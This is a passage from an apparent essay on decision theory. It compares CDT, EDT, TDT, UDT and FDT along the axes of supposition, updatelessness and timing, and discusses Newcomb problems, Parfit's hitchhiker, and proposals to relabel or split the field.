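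The philosopher Brian Weatherson starts from the related principle that an agent who will face only one real choice should, when the time comes, do whatever she should plan to do. The cautious agent violates this principle by planning on the gamble and then preferring the $3,000, and Weatherson argues that only r(p) = p satisfies it. With further assumptions, he derives a form of CDT in which a choice must still look best to an agent who supposes that she will make it. He grants that violating the principle does not by itself lead to a sure loss. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the plan and the later act should be evaluated separately, because part of the plan's value came from the $10,000 the agent would have won on tails.

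### Where the named theories fall

All five theories in the next table use expected utility, so the table covers only supposition and timing.

| | What the agent supposes | Standpoint | How later choices relate to earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | sets her act | after observing | undecided; in practice she solves the problem afresh |
| EDT | conditions on her act | after observing | undecided; in practice she solves the problem afresh |
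| TDT | sets her procedure's output | after observing | undecided |
| UDT1.1 | supposes that her procedure has a certain policy; Dai would condition on this | before observing | she follows the best policy |
| FDT | sets her procedure's output in the 2017 paper; undecided whether conditioning on it also counts | before observing in the paper; undecided for Demski | undecided; the printed rule covers a single choice |

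FDT has an undecided entry in every column, which helps explain why people who argue about it so often misunderstand each other. Some entries that look settled also depend on unfinished work. Setting a procedure's output requires an account of logical counterfactuals, and a commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* thinks even this would not be enough. In the commenter's view, it would yield only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates with exact copies of itself, down to the source code, and someone would still have to define when two different programs are similar enough.

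Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, raised the same problem in the 2021 conversation. He asked how to estimate the number of extra votes his candidate gets when he votes, since the standard answer is one. Demski said he would ask how strongly his decision correlates with other people's, after setting aside some of what he knows. But he thought very few voters are moved by such reasoning, so he should mostly act as if he had one vote.

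### Restating "FDT beats EDT"

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better than EDT on several problems. An agent who switches from EDT to FDT makes three changes at once, and we can find out what each contributes by making them one at a time.

| Change | Problem | Choice before the change | Choice after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops updating on what she sees | Parfit's hitchhiker | keeps the money | pays the driver |
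| She conditions on her procedure's output instead of her act | The cosmic ray | takes $1 | takes $100 |
| She sets the output instead of conditioning on it | A predictor who looks only at a gene | one box | two boxes |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, people who would pay do far better on average than people who would refuse. An agent who conditions on her choice, as EDT recommends, gets the whole gain just by judging policies from the standpoint she had in the desert. A programmer could confirm this by running different programs in a simulation of the case. This result is a reason to favor updatelessness, but not to prefer FDT to an updateless form of EDT.

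The cosmic ray reverses the agent's decision after her procedure has produced an answer. Her act of taking $100 is evidence that a ray has struck, but her procedure's answer "take $100" is not. So an evidential theorist can take the $100 too, if she conditions on the answer.

The case where the predictor looks only at a gene is the one case of the three that sets conditioning against intervening. Among people with the same gene, those who take both boxes are $1,000 richer, but across the whole population, one-boxers are richer as long as the gene still predicts their choices. An experiment could measure both differences and test whether the correlation survives among agents who all reason this way, but it could not establish which comparison should guide the choice.

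A forum post from September 2022 objects to judging FDT against CDT by which earns more, because the two theories define an agent differently. Its author invents "genetic decision theory", which counts everyone with the same genes as one agent. Followers of this theory would cooperate with their identical twins in the prisoner's dilemma, so one could claim that it outperforms CDT. Commenters replied that a twin who made decisions differently would defect and take advantage of them. This seems a good answer, because whether two people choose alike is a matter of fact. The author agreed that the genetic view is bad, but thought we should reject it for predicting the twin badly, not for earning less.

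### The case for waiting

The hitchhiker also shows that the axes are not independent. An agent who conditions will pay if she stops updating, but TDT's agent pays while still updating, because her rescue varies with the output she supposes. An observer who sees an agent pay can't tell which kind she is. She might even follow CDT and care about gratitude. The July post recommends testing agents on a set of problems that vary one feature at a time. It adds that almost any pattern of choices can be made to fit expected utility by including things like disappointment among the outcomes.

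The distinction between causal and evidential theories may be a mistake. Demski expects CDT and EDT to agree more often than people think once their agents learn from experience. If a predictor knows the agent's choice better than she does, she can't show by experiment that her choice doesn't cause the prediction, so even a follower of CDT may learn to take one box. If the predictor knows no more about her choice than she does, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and a follower of EDT learns to take both. Demski notes that this argument relies on contentious assumptions about how CDT learns. Garrabrant suspected that the causal-or-evidential question might not make sense for an agent who correctly identifies with her algorithm, and he hoped that a later framework would make it go away. A vocabulary that required every theory to be labeled causal or evidential would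 preserve a question that may be badly posed.

Philosophers have not settled what "causal" means either. Gallow recounts in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Later writers introduced the name and emphasized causation, and philosophers have since written entire articles about what is causal about the theory. In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that "counterfactual decision theory" is different from CDT and better, but Gallow disputes this.

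*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* would not only name the axes but also assign them to separate fields. Decision theory would keep the choice between causal and evidential reasoning, and commitment theory would study updatelessness. The fields would still overlap because working out what it would have been good to commit to requires counterfactuals, as the proposal's author acknowledges. In Yudkowsky's example of the copy made on Monday, the agent's supposition rule determines which commitment she makes on Tuesday.

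Carlsmith's objection applies to any system of labels. He thinks philosophers too easily start arguing about which choice deserves to be called "rational" when they should look at the choice itself. The label "winning" is no better, because two-boxers can say that taking $1,000 instead of nothing is winning. He suggests imagining many practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box is full every time you take only that box and empty every time you take both, whatever tricks you try. Carlsmith expects that when you then play for real money, you will feel that you already know what each choice leads to.

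He also warns that his advice could help people evade criticism. A one-boxer can declare that CDT is wrong and then, when someone points out the odd consequences of her own view, say that people just use words differently. A plain description makes this harder. "She judges policies by her probabilities before the toss, and pays $100 after heads" commits its author to a particular choice in a particular case, and it will still be clear if researchers later change how they classify decision theories.
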